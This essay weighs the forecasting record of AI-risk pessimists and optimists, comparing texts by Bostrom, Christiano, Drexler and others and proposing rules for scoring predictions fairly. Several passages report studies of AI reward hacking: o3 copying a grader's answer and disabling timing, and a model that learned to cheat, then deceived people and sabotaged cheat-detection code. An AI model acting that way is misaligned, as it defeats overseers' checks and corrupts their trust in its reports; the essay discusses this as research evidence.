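The two verdicts are about different people, so they don't conflict, even though Bostrom belongs to both circles. Reboil's *Extropy*, an index of the group's magazine, lists seven authors for an article called "Future Forecasts" in issue 15: Gregory Benford, Stephen Bridge, Drexler, FM-2030, Mark Miller, Max More and Szabo. The number of authors and the two names match Tabarrok's description, so this is almost certainly the article he scored. The list doesn't include Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Hanson or anyone Matthews names from the 2015 panel. The failed forecasts are evidence about the people Bostrom associated with in the 1990s, but he didn't make them himself.

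It isn't clear which camp the 1995 forecasts should count against. *The Tomorrow People*, McClellan's 1995 Observer profile of the Extropians, described them as a "boundlessly optimistic Californian cult" who wanted people to stop fretting about the future. A critic who uses their forecasts to discredit today's pessimists is therefore blaming pessimists for optimists' mistakes. The critic could reply that both groups trusted the same style of speculation, which is roughly why Matthews mentions the Extropians. That would be a fair criticism of the method, but it would apply to hopeful speculation as well.

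Matthews's sample has a different weakness. He says that most of the names at the conference were new to him and that he doesn't remember all of them. The three conversations he does recall were with Askell, Shlegeris and Chris Olah, who then worked at Google and later co-founded Anthropic. All three became prominent in AI. Anyone he met who left the field, or who spent the decade on an idea that went nowhere, had less chance of staying in his memory. The panel is a better sample, because the organisers chose it in 2015 without knowing what would happen. (Matthews now works for the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which funds much of this community, though in 2015 he was one of its critics.)

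The claims differ even more than the people. The seven people Tabarrok chose named specific years. Matthews credits his group with "an openness to the idea that AI could prove hugely important" and says they expected it would probably improve quite quickly. Someone can be open to an idea while giving it a 10% chance, so it is hard to be wrong by being open to one.

Swapping the two standards reverses the verdicts. By Matthews's standard, the Extropians did very well. In the companion piece to his review of the forecasts, Tabarrok describes reading the group's archived forum and being "constantly surprised" by how much of the modern debate about AI and existential risk its members had covered by 1996. The magazine issue that carried the group's "Future Forecasts" also carried "Introduction to Digital Cash," more than a decade before Bitcoin, and Tabarrok names Szabo and two other Extropians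 as the likely candidates for Bitcoin's anonymous inventor. A scorer could call the Extropians visionaries or cranks depending on which of those two articles they chose.

By Tabarrok's standard, the people at the 2015 conference would need to have named dates. Matthews offers some dated forecasts from their community, but they are from 2024. At the end of that year, Cotra and the forecaster Peter Wildeford made predictions about AI in 2025 that Matthews calls "very, very accurate", although they underestimated AI companies' revenue. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure in 2026, and when Matthews wrote, the total was on track for $650 billion to $700 billion. These forecasters were right about AI's direction and, if anything, too cautious. But they had already watched ChatGPT succeed, so their accuracy is weak evidence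 of how well anyone could have forecast AI in 2015.

A scorer can also reach different verdicts on the same person by choosing texts from different years. Max More, who founded and edited the Extropians' magazine, was one of the seven forecasters. In a recent conversation published by Turing Church, he doubts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence or solve ageing in the near future. A scorer could class him as an enthusiast from his 1995 writing and as a capability skeptic from this conversation. His interviewer's views have moved in the opposite direction. He used to find the Extropians' dates unrealistically optimistic and has become far more hopeful since the AI boom.

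### What the later texts predicted

A table makes it easier to see which choices matter. The one below compares the 1995 forecasts with five texts from 2014 to 2019, using four questions:

- Would AI matter greatly by 2026?
- Would progress come mainly from insight, meaning new ideas about how to build AI, or from scale, meaning more computing power and data?
- Would trained systems game their objectives, by scoring well without doing what people wanted?
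- Would a catastrophe follow?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom gave no early date. He allowed that progress might depend on either insight or scale. One missing idea might hold AI back for years and then let it leap past human ability, or computers might already be powerful enough to run many copies of a human-level program as soon as someone wrote one. He was much more definite about objectives, arguing that a very capable AI would satisfy the letter of its goal in ways its makers would hate, and that an AI working for a reward signal might seize control of the signal. He treated disaster as a plausible default outcome unless people first solved the problem of control.

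"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Paul Christiano and three colleagues, is a much more cautious paper. Its running example is a cleaning robot that earns a reward when it sees no mess. The robot might game this reward by shutting off its cameras or covering the mess with something it cannot see through. Amodei and colleagues expected such gaming to become more common as AI systems and their surroundings grew more complex. They chose to write about accidents with ordinary machine learning instead of superintelligence, so the paper does not forecast a catastrophe.

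Drexler, who also wrote the 1995 forecasts, published *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) through Bostrom's institute at Oxford. He expected advanced AI to take the form of many services, such as translation or programming, instead of one agent with its own goals. He expected AI to speed up AI research as developers automated more of their work, without any single program rewriting itself. He also argued that training a system with rewards doesn't make it an agent that seeks reward. He thought AI services could still be dangerous in the wrong hands, but that a well-prepared world could withstand even badly behaved superintelligent agents.

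Christiano published "What failure looks like" in March 2019. In the first half, he describes AI getting steadily better at whatever people can measure. A police force might use it to reduce reported crimes when people wanted less actual crime, and over time such substitutions would leave humanity unable to control its future. In the second half, training accidentally produces systems that seek influence and behave well for as long as that helps them. Christiano assumed that machine learning, if it kept improving, would probably produce systems that understand the world in detail. This assumption was less daring than it would have been in 2014, because OpenAI had presented the language model GPT-2 a month earlier.

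The text representing the capability skeptic is Brooks's 2014 essay, in which he wrote that malevolent AI was centuries away and that recent advances in machine learning were a small part of what a thinking machine would need.

### The evidence by 2026

By Matthews's figures, companies spend $650 billion on AI in a year, which is enough to show that the technology is now very important, even if the spending turns out to be unwise. AI has not produced the 30% annual economic growth that some in the AI risk community expect, and Matthews still doubts that it will.

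The evidence is mixed on whether AI progress came more from insight or from scale. Computing power contributed more up to 2023, according to the figures that Gundlach and colleagues started from, but the transformer and reasoning models were both large new ideas.

The evidence that trained systems game their objectives is strong. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) describes what OpenAI's o3 did when asked to make a program run faster. The model searched the computer's memory for the correct answer the grading program had already computed, returned it, and disabled the timing of the run. This behavior is very close to that of the cleaning robot that shuts off its cameras.

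How often a model games its scoring depends on the tests. METR found cheating in 39 of 128 runs (30%) on one set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%) on a broader set of software tasks. METR suggested this might be partly because the model could see the whole scoring function in the research tasks. A pessimist could quote the first figure and an optimist the second, and both would be accurate. Either figure confirms that gaming happens. Amodei and colleagues also expected gaming to become more common as systems grew more complex, but two rates for a single model can't test that.

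A system that exploits a loophole may want a high score, or it may just have picked up a habit that happened to earn rewards in training. Højmark and colleagues addressed this question in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. They took versions of o3 from successive stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader favored one thing while its users or developers wanted another, and observed which it followed. Later versions followed the grader more often.

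This result is awkward for Drexler but doesn't refute him. He had argued that training with rewards does not by itself make a system seek reward, and a trend in one run of one model doesn't rule out systems that don't. But anyone who concluded from his report that reward-seeking was a confusion rather than a real possibility now has good reason to reconsider. The result also supports Bostrom's worry about reward signals, although Bostrom thought a dangerous AI might behave well while it was weak, whereas o3 cheated openly, which gave people a warning.

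| Text | Would AI matter greatly by 2026? | Insight or scale? | Would trained systems game their objectives? | Would a catastrophe follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extropian forecasts of lifespans and asteroid eaters, 1995 | No claim | No claim | No claim | No claim |
| Bostrom, 2014 | No early date | Either | Yes: **right** | A plausible default: open |
| Brooks, 2014 | No: **wrong** | Insight: mixed | No claim | Not for centuries: open |
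| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | No claim | No claim | Yes: **right** | No claim |
| Drexler, 2019 | No early date | Research that AI increasingly automates: mixed | Rewards need not create reward-seekers: mixed | Avoidable with preparation: open |
| Christiano, 2019 | No early date | Machine learning, if it keeps improving: **right** | Yes: **right** | Possible, and gradual at first: open |

### Which rows favour which camp

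Suppose a scorer adds a point for each "right", subtracts one for each "wrong" and ignores everything else. Christiano gets 2, Bostrom and Amodei's group get 1 each, Drexler and the 1995 forecasters get 0, and Brooks gets −1. The pessimists look best if Christiano represents them and Brooks represents the optimists. Bregman's verdict relies on a similar pairing of a careful forecaster with a dismissive skeptic.

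A scorer can make the optimists look right by using the 1995 forecasts to represent the pessimists, on the grounds that Bostrom and Yudkowsky came from the same group. The scorer can then represent the optimists with Brooks's dated predictions about technology instead of his 2014 essay. The 1995 forecasts included asteroid eaters, which never came, while Brooks's predictions were sober, and Brooks (2020), in *predictions scorecard 2020 january 01*, had already marked five of them as entirely accurate. The scorer hasn't misquoted anybody, but scoring these texts doesn't test whether AI is dangerous.

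The choice of skeptic matters too. The psychologist Gary Marcus's 2018 paper "Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal" lists ten weaknesses of deep learning and concludes that researchers would have to add other techniques to reach general intelligence. Replacing Brooks with Marcus would remove the "wrong" and raise the skeptics' score from −1 to 0, because Marcus did not say that AI was centuries away. The score would rise without any correct prediction, since his claim about other techniques is still in dispute. People can disagree over whether reasoning models are an addition to deep learning or more of the same.

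Some verdicts in the table don't depend on which text is chosen. All three pessimist texts from 2014 to 2019 were right about systems gaming their objectives. This is the most secure result in the table, although the texts aren't independent, because Christiano helped write the 2016 paper. Most of the researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2016 also took Russell's version of the problem seriously, so the result gives the pessimists little advantage over an ordinary machine-learning researcher.

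None of the three pessimist texts predicted that AI would matter greatly by 2026, either. This is surprising because it is the correct prediction that people, including Matthews, most often credit to the pessimists. The pessimists appear to win on this question in the table only because Brooks made a definite claim and was wrong. Some people in the pessimists' circle did expect AI early, as Ord's 2017 exercise at Oxford shows, but a scorer who read only the best-known publications would not find those forecasts.

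How a scorer classifies the texts also affects the result. Amodei and colleagues made no claim about catastrophe, so a strict scorer might leave their paper out of the pessimists' corpus, even though Christiano, a coauthor, put the risk at about 10% three years later. Drexler could go in either camp. Counting him as a pessimist, because he worked at Bostrom's institute and took the dangers seriously, makes the pessimists' record on reward-seeking mixed. Counting him as an optimist keeps that record clean and gives the optimists a much more thoughtful representative than Brooks.

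### A question the table leaves out

Questions can be cherry-picked as easily as texts. The table omits the question of whether one project would suddenly leave the rest of the world behind, which was the main subject of the Foom debate and the basis of Sacks's complaint about the "doomers".

Bostrom thought AI would more likely go from roughly human level to superintelligence within minutes to a few years than over decades, and that a fast enough transition could put one project in charge. Drexler expected progress to come from many developers and tools. Christiano explicitly set aside the scenario of a single AI that takes everyone by surprise. So far, several leading companies have stayed close to one another, as Drexler and Christiano would have expected.

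If a scorer adds this question and marks it on the evidence so far, Bostrom falls from 1 to 0 and Drexler rises from 0 to 1. One added question thus puts the pessimist's most famous book behind the report that criticizes its picture of AI. A defender of Bostrom could reasonably object that the book's timeline starts at human-level AI, which may not have arrived yet. On that reading, the question would stay open for both men and Bostrom would keep his lead.

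Christiano comes out ahead of both of them with or without the extra question. This is a good reason to take his post seriously, but he wrote it five years after Bostrom's book, when machine learning was already the leading approach. Someone comparing the two men's foresight would need to know what Christiano was predicting in 2014.

### Whether only the last question counts

A critic might say that the exercise misses the point. People are risk pessimists because they think AI is fairly likely to cause a catastrophe, and every entry about that is either open or empty. On this view, it doesn't matter much that a camp predicted cheating chatbots or large investments, since being right about those doesn't show that it is right about catastrophe.

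The critic is right that success on the other questions doesn't count as success on the last one. Many people who say "the pessimists were right" mean that AI became important, and then expect their audience to worry more about extinction. Matthews is more careful. He doesn't count it as an error that he failed to adopt the group's exact view of the dangers, since its members disagreed about those in 2015 and still do. But he also says he now has much more trust in the people who predicted transformative AI "and associated dangers", though only the prediction of transformative AI has much support from events.

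The other questions still matter, because most arguments for catastrophe depend on them. If AI never became powerful, it could hardly take control of anything. If trained systems reliably did what their makers intended, Bostrom's and Christiano's arguments would each have lost a main step. A forecast tests an argument if it could have failed and its failure would have weakened the argument, even if it isn't the final test.

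A calculation shows how much such a test can be worth. Suppose a reader in 2016 gave catastrophe a 10% chance. The reader thought that if the world was heading for one, the chance of seeing AI systems game their objectives by 2026 was 95%, and that if it wasn't, the chance was still 70%, because cheating is common and people can often correct it. After seeing the gaming, the reader should raise the chance of catastrophe to

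(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.70) ≈ 13%.

If no gaming had appeared, the chance would have fallen to

(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.30) ≈ 2%.

So the pessimists' success on this question should move the reader only from 10% to 13%, while a failure would have removed most of the reader's concern. Success counts for less than failure here because the reader already expected the gaming, whether or not the pessimists were right about the risk. With other numbers, the changes would be larger or smaller.

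*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, examines the link between gaming and more serious harm. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on real programming tasks where cheating worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to deceive people and cooperate with imaginary attackers, which nobody had trained it to do. When they asked it to help write code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

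This is better evidence for the pessimists than another example of cheating would be, because it shows one bad habit leading to a worse one, as Christiano had feared. But when the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks, it kept cheating but mostly stopped the other bad behaviour. Someone who gave the reader's 70% figure because people can often correct such problems would have expected this kind of remedy. However, the remedy worked on a model that the researchers already knew was cheating, and Christiano was worried about systems that hide it.

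## Rules for choosing texts before scoring them

The choice of authors and questions can reverse a verdict, so a scorer should choose them by a rule set before scoring. Such a rule doesn't guarantee that reviewers will agree. In two 2022 reviews of futurists, people who write about what the future will be like, both reviewers took their authors from a ready-made group, but one judged the futurists' record fine and the other judged it poor.

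In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, replied to people who think planning for advanced AI is pointless because nobody can predict the distant future. He vaguely remembered that people call Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein the "Big Three" of science fiction, so he searched for the phrase and took the names that came up. He thought that choosing them would not favour people who happened to have been right, because the three were famous for their stories.

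Karnofsky commissioned the research firm Arb Research to find and score the three men's predictions. Arb gathered 475 files, about a third of their nonfiction, and Karnofsky counted only the predictions about events at least 30 years away. Most predictions had no date, so Arb generally gave them the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions.

Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. He reviewed eight of its 14 names and left out the others, mostly because he could find little to grade. Five of the eight had made too few checkable predictions for a firm percentage. Of the other three, Ray Kurzweil was right on 4 of 59 predictions (7%), Patrick Dixon on 8 of 79 (10%), and Michio Kaku on 3% of what must have been about 17. Together, the three were right about 8% of the time.

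Arb's marks for the novelists were much better:

| Author | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate without the unclear ones | Hit rate if the unclear ones count as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |
| All three | 171 | 218 | 69 | 44% | 37% |

### How much of the gap comes from the choice of authors

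The two reviews' scores are 36 points apart, but the reviews differ in how they marked predictions as well as in which authors they covered. Luu counted a near miss as a miss, while Karnofsky left near misses out. That difference in marking explains little of the gap. The novelists still get 37% if all 69 of Arb's unclear predictions count as wrong, which is harsher than Luu's own rule.

Luu was also stricter about wording. He excluded anything an author said "may" happen, and marked a prediction wrong if any part of it failed. Kurzweil expected people in 2009 to use personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books, and Luu marked this wrong because only the book-sized ones existed. Arb, by contrast, marked right a passage saying that the computer's power to foster creativity "may well be utilized to its fullest". But a marker would have to reject about 134 of the novelists'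 171 predictions marked right to lower their score from 37% to 8% through strictness alone. Luu did not re-mark the whole set, but he thought the novelists would still score significantly higher than his futurists once near misses counted against them.

Kurzweil's record allows a better estimate because other people have marked it more leniently than Luu did. For *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) asked volunteers to grade 172 of Kurzweil's predictions about 2009. One group gave grades of "true" or "weakly true" 42% of the time, and a second group did so 30% of the time. But Luu marked a different list of predictions, so the difference between these results and Luu's could reflect the choice of predictions as well as the choice of marker.

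Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with 105 predictions about 2019, and this time Karnofsky and Luu both commented on the same votes. Karnofsky noted that false or weakly false grades outnumbered true or weakly true ones by almost three to one, so about a quarter of the decided grades were favourable. Only 12% of the grades were plain "true". Luu averaged the grades for each prediction and found that three of the 105 averages (3%) rounded to "true". His method is harsh because "true" is at the end of the scale, so any dissenting grade pulls the average away from it. But 32 averages rounded to "false", so even among the 35 that rounded to "true" or "false", only 9% were "true".

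Lenient marking therefore raises Kurzweil's score from between 3% and 9% to about 25%, a gain of 16 to 22 points. If it did the same for Luu's other futurists, marking would explain about half of the 36-point gap and the choice of authors the other half. Judging by the 2009 predictions, marking may explain more than that. With undecided grades excluded, the two groups of volunteers scored Kurzweil at 48% and 34%, close to the novelists' 44%. Marking probably accounts for at least half of the disagreement, though this estimate is rough because it rests on one author.

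Both rules kept the reviewer from hand-picking authors who suited him, but the selection still reflected the preferences of whoever made the list. One of Karnofsky's readers suggested that science-fiction writers may need to be fairly good at prediction for their books to become classics, since a story set in a future that now looks ridiculous tends to fall out of favour. Wikipedia's list probably over-represents poor forecasters, because people become known as futurists by making bold claims. Luu also added some better forecasters from memory, and warned that this could bias his conclusions about which methods work.

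In *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report*, Spicer later had OpenAI's o1 re-mark a small part of Arb's data, a single newspaper article by Asimov in which Arb had found 14 predictions. The model listed 15, which corresponded to 10 of Arb's, and gave seven of those ten the same mark as Arb. Spicer reports the agreement as over 60%, but with only ten predictions the true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Two markers assigning marks at random, in the same proportions as Arb's marks for Asimov, would agree about 36% of the time.

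The model's scores were generally harsher than Arb's at first, and Spicer adjusted his instructions to bring them closer, so the final agreement is partly a result of his adjustments. The early scores are more useful evidence because he had not yet tuned the model much. They also fit Luu's complaint that Arb was generous.

### A database, a literature survey and a panel

A scorer can avoid choosing authors by collecting every prediction on a subject. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used 257 predictions about AI, made from the 1950s onwards, that two MIRI researchers had found in a systematic search of the literature. This method makes it hard to leave out an inconvenient author on purpose, but the result still isn't a fair sample of opinion. An early post on the data, *AI timeline predictions*, describes the list as "necessarily incomplete". According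 to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, people who predict AI in public also give earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys.

Armstrong and Sotala analysed only the 95 of 257 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI. This excluded much of what the pessimists were saying. For example, they set aside Stephen Omohundro's 2008 argument that many kinds of AI system would behave in potentially dangerous ways, because they classed it as an "issue".

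Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the dates experts predicted looked no different from non-experts' dates, and Brooks relied on this finding in 2014. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that Armstrong and Sotala had misread their spreadsheet. They mistook a column recording how each person had arrived at a prediction for a list of experts, so Brooks, Kurzweil and three others were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was a mistake.

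When Armstrong sorted the predictions by who made them, 54% of those from researchers working on general AI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, against 27% of those from other AI researchers and 13% of those from people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists. The data are sparse, but they show that people can be put in the wrong group even when the sampling frame is good. Grace could find the error only because the authors had published their data.

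The closest parallel to judging a camp by its quotations comes from climate science. People who doubt global warming sometimes quote alarming lines from the 1970s to argue that scientists then predicted an ice age. For example, the columnist George Will quoted the phrase "extensive Northern Hemisphere glaciation" from a 1976 paper in *Science*. The paper was about natural trends over thousands of years and explicitly excluded the effects of burning fossil fuels.

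In "The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus" (2008), Thomas Peterson, William Connolley and John Fleck tested the claim that scientists in the 1970s agreed the climate would cool. They searched for peer-reviewed articles from 1965 to 1979 that bore on the climate of the coming decades or century, and found 71. Seven pointed to cooling, 44 to warming and 20 to neither. They also counted citations, because a few famous papers might have mattered more than many obscure ones. The cooling papers had only about 12% of the citations.

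The survey is a good check on selected quotations because it shows how much writing they were selected from. But Peterson and his colleagues knew how the climate had changed when they sorted the papers, and they counted what scientists published, not what the public heard. Searching peer-reviewed journals would work badly for AI risk because before 2020 the pessimists made much of their case in books, blog posts and talks, most of which the search would miss.

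The Forecasting Research Institute sorted people into camps by their stated views of the risk. For "Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk" (2024), Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues had 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 skeptics spend eight weeks discussing their reasons. Over that time, the concerned group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The medians are so far apart that there is little doubt which camp is which.

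That clarity depends on the date in the question. When the researchers asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the medians were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics, so both groups look pessimistic over that period. The groups also differed in background. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-range questions, while the concerned participants mostly worked on AI or its risks. If one group turns out to be more accurate, the reason could be its training rather than its view of AI.

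### Step 1: State the claim

The scorer should write down one claim that could be false and say what would show it to be false. For example, a reader can check the claim that "by the end of 2019, most risk pessimists who wrote about trained AI systems had predicted that such systems would game their objectives," but "the pessimists were right" is too vague to check.

Karnofsky and Luu were partly answering different questions. Karnofsky asked whether past futurists were hopeless, and a hit rate near half on difficult predictions was enough for him to say no. Luu asked which methods could support a confident forecast, which is a much harder test. People can also agree on a hit rate and still disagree about how good it is. According to a 2002 paper, about 45% of the forecasts in *The Year 2000*, a well-known book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, were accurate. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy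 concluded that Kahn and Wiener were grossly overconfident, because he read them as 90% to 95% sure. Karnofsky thought 45% was respectable for interesting predictions and treated the overconfidence as a separate fault.

Whoever writes the sentence now knows what has happened since, and can choose a claim that is bound to pass. An opponent should therefore approve the sentence or add another. There may also be no checkable claim that both sides care about. Rosenberg and colleagues looked for events before 2030 that would bring their two groups closer together. The best they found was an evaluator concluding that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. They estimated that learning whether this had happened would close only about 5% of the gap.

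### Step 2: Define the camp by a rule

A workable rule would be to count as a pessimist anyone who wrote before 2020 that AI had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe this century. The scorer then can't add or remove people because of how their other predictions turned out.

But hardly anyone published a probability in those years. *Superintelligence* gives no overall probability, so a strict version of the rule would exclude Bostrom and keep a blogger who gave a percentage. The scorer can also admit verbal statements if two readers independently agree that the author thought a catastrophe fairly likely. This brings back some judgment, but it is better than excluding the camp's most famous book.

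A scorer should also repeat the count with cutoffs of 5% and 20%. Christiano's estimate of about 10% puts him at the 10% cutoff, and he did best of the pessimists in the comparison of texts from 2014 to 2019, so the verdict may depend on whether he counts as one.

The rule must not classify people by the prediction being tested. If "pessimist" means someone who expected powerful AI soon, pessimists will be right about rapid progress by definition, and their record will exclude Bostrom's later dates.

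### Step 3: Publish the frame

Readers need the full list of authors and texts, the searches that produced it, what the scorer left out, and when the scorer stopped reading. Garfinkel regretted not having explained how he found his examples. Karnofsky did better by disclosing that he had looked briefly at the novelists' predictions, to see whether they were relevant, before commissioning Arb. He also said that he had not tried other authors and discarded the results.

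The best frame is a list compiled before 2020, because its compiler could not have known who would look wise in 2026. The smallest frame is a single document, such as the book of the Foom debate, which covers only two people.

Any sampling frame made of texts gives more weight to people who write a lot. Clarke supplied 325 of the 458 predictions (71%) that Arb scored for the three novelists, so the combined result mostly reflects his accuracy. Similarly, a frame made of everything the pessimists posted online before 2020 would contain a great deal of Yudkowsky's writing.

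Giving every author equal weight can distort the score when one of them made few predictions. In Arb's strictest category, difficult technology predictions with a definite date, the three novelists got 11 right and 7 wrong, which is 61%. If each man counts equally, the average falls to 46%, because Heinlein had only one prediction with a clear result in the category, and that wrong prediction counts for a third of the score. It would be better to draw the same number of predictions at random from each author, say ten, and to report separately on anyone who made fewer.

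Weighting cannot recover the views of people who kept quiet, such as the speakers who asked their audience in 2018 not to repeat their early dates.

### Step 4: Let each side nominate texts

A mechanical search can miss the texts that a camp's members considered most important, perhaps because they were talks or used unusual vocabulary. Letting each camp nominate a few texts fixes this and makes it harder for the losing camp to complain that the scorer ignored its best work.

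The main danger is choosing texts with hindsight. Pessimists asked today would probably nominate Christiano's 2019 post, and optimists would probably choose Drexler over Brooks. Suppose a camp has 20 texts with ten predictions each, and each prediction has a 50% chance of being right. If the camp's supporters nominate the three texts that turned out best, the predictions in them will be right about 73% of the time on average. If its rivals nominate the three worst, the figure will be about 27%, and the 46-point difference comes entirely from knowing the results.

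Hindsight can also affect the choice of authors. In *Who's track record of AI predictions would you like to see evaluated?* (January 2025), Spicer asked forum readers whose record to score next. This was a sensible way to find out what people would use, but readers are likely to name people whose predictions already look strikingly good or bad.

A nomination should count only if somebody had recommended the text in writing before 2020, for instance on a reading list or university syllabus. Each side should also nominate texts for the other. Readers can then see how much hindsight mattered by comparing the verdict based on a side's own nominations with the verdict based on its opponents'. If the two match, hindsight did little harm.

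### Step 5: Have people who don't know the outcomes extract the predictions

The people who extract the predictions should finish before scoring begins, and different people should do the scoring. Otherwise, people may dismiss a clear miss as a figure of speech, or count a vague remark as a forecast because it came true.

Whoever chooses the texts should also copy the passage around each prediction. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that space travel would come "not fifty years from now, but much sooner". One of Karnofsky's readers objected when Arb marked this wrong, since Sputnik flew eight years later. The reader then checked his own copy of the book and found the line in a discussion of hospitals for old people on the Moon, which made Arb's reading much more plausible. In Asimov's case, the passage contradicted Arb's reading. Arb had recorded him as predicting permanent space cities within ten years,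 but after another reader questioned this, Arb found that the passage gave no date nearer than the year 3000.

Extractors also need rules for vague statements. In *AI timeline prediction data*, Armstrong used only dates that an author gave or the midpoint of a range, but he had to decide whether "within thirty years" was a range or an end date. Armstrong and Sotala warn against strengthening or weakening an argument when making it checkable, but they suggest replacing the philosopher J. R. Lucas's claim that AI is impossible with the claim that programmers will have to deal with self-reference, which they consider more likely to be true. The new claim may be a useful prediction, but a scorer who credited Lucas with it would make his record look better than it is.

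Scorers probably can't be fully blind to the outcomes, since everybody now knows that AI advanced quickly. Whoever runs the study can still hide the authors' names, recruit scorers who don't follow the subject, and have two of them work separately. A language model trained only on text from before 2020 would come closer to being blind. The o1 model that Spicer used was not blind in this sense, and the number of predictions it found in Asimov's article varied from 12 to 17 between runs. If six predictions were right, the hit rate would be 50% with a count of 12 and 35% with a count of 17.

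Ratings of difficulty also need protection from hindsight. Arb's scorers guessed how far each prediction had departed from the conventional wisdom of its day, but they did so in 2022, when a prediction that had come true could easily seem obvious.

Because mistakes will remain, the scorer should publish every passage with its mark. Arb offered readers $5 for each spreadsheet cell it changed because of their criticism. One reader pointed out that Arb had wrongly credited Heinlein with foreseeing automatic control of all aircraft, and Arb agreed to downgrade the mark to ambiguous. Arb's project took about eight person-weeks, five of them to collect the texts, so a model that did all the extraction and marking would save at most three.

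### Step 6: Report the verdict under several corpora

The scorer should give separate results for the whole frame, the texts each side nominated, and the texts cited most at the time. Peterson and his colleagues did a simple version of this by counting both papers and citations. Cooling accounted for 10% of the papers and 12% of the citations, so neither count supported the claim of a consensus. Heinlein's results depend more on which predictions are counted. He was right on 32% of all the predictions that Arb could settle, but on only one of the 17 difficult ones.

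When a scorer uses several corpora, each camp will probably quote the one it likes. The scorer should therefore name the main corpus in advance and explain why it suits the claim. For a claim about how reliable pessimists are, that would be a random sample from the whole camp. The other corpora serve as checks, and if one reverses the verdict, the scorer has to report that as prominently as the main result.

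Agreement between corpora can also look stronger than it is when they share texts. If Christiano's post appears among the most-cited texts, the pessimists' nominations, and the full frame, one correct prediction in it will improve all three results. The scorer should report how much the corpora overlap and recalculate the verdict without any text that appears in all of them.
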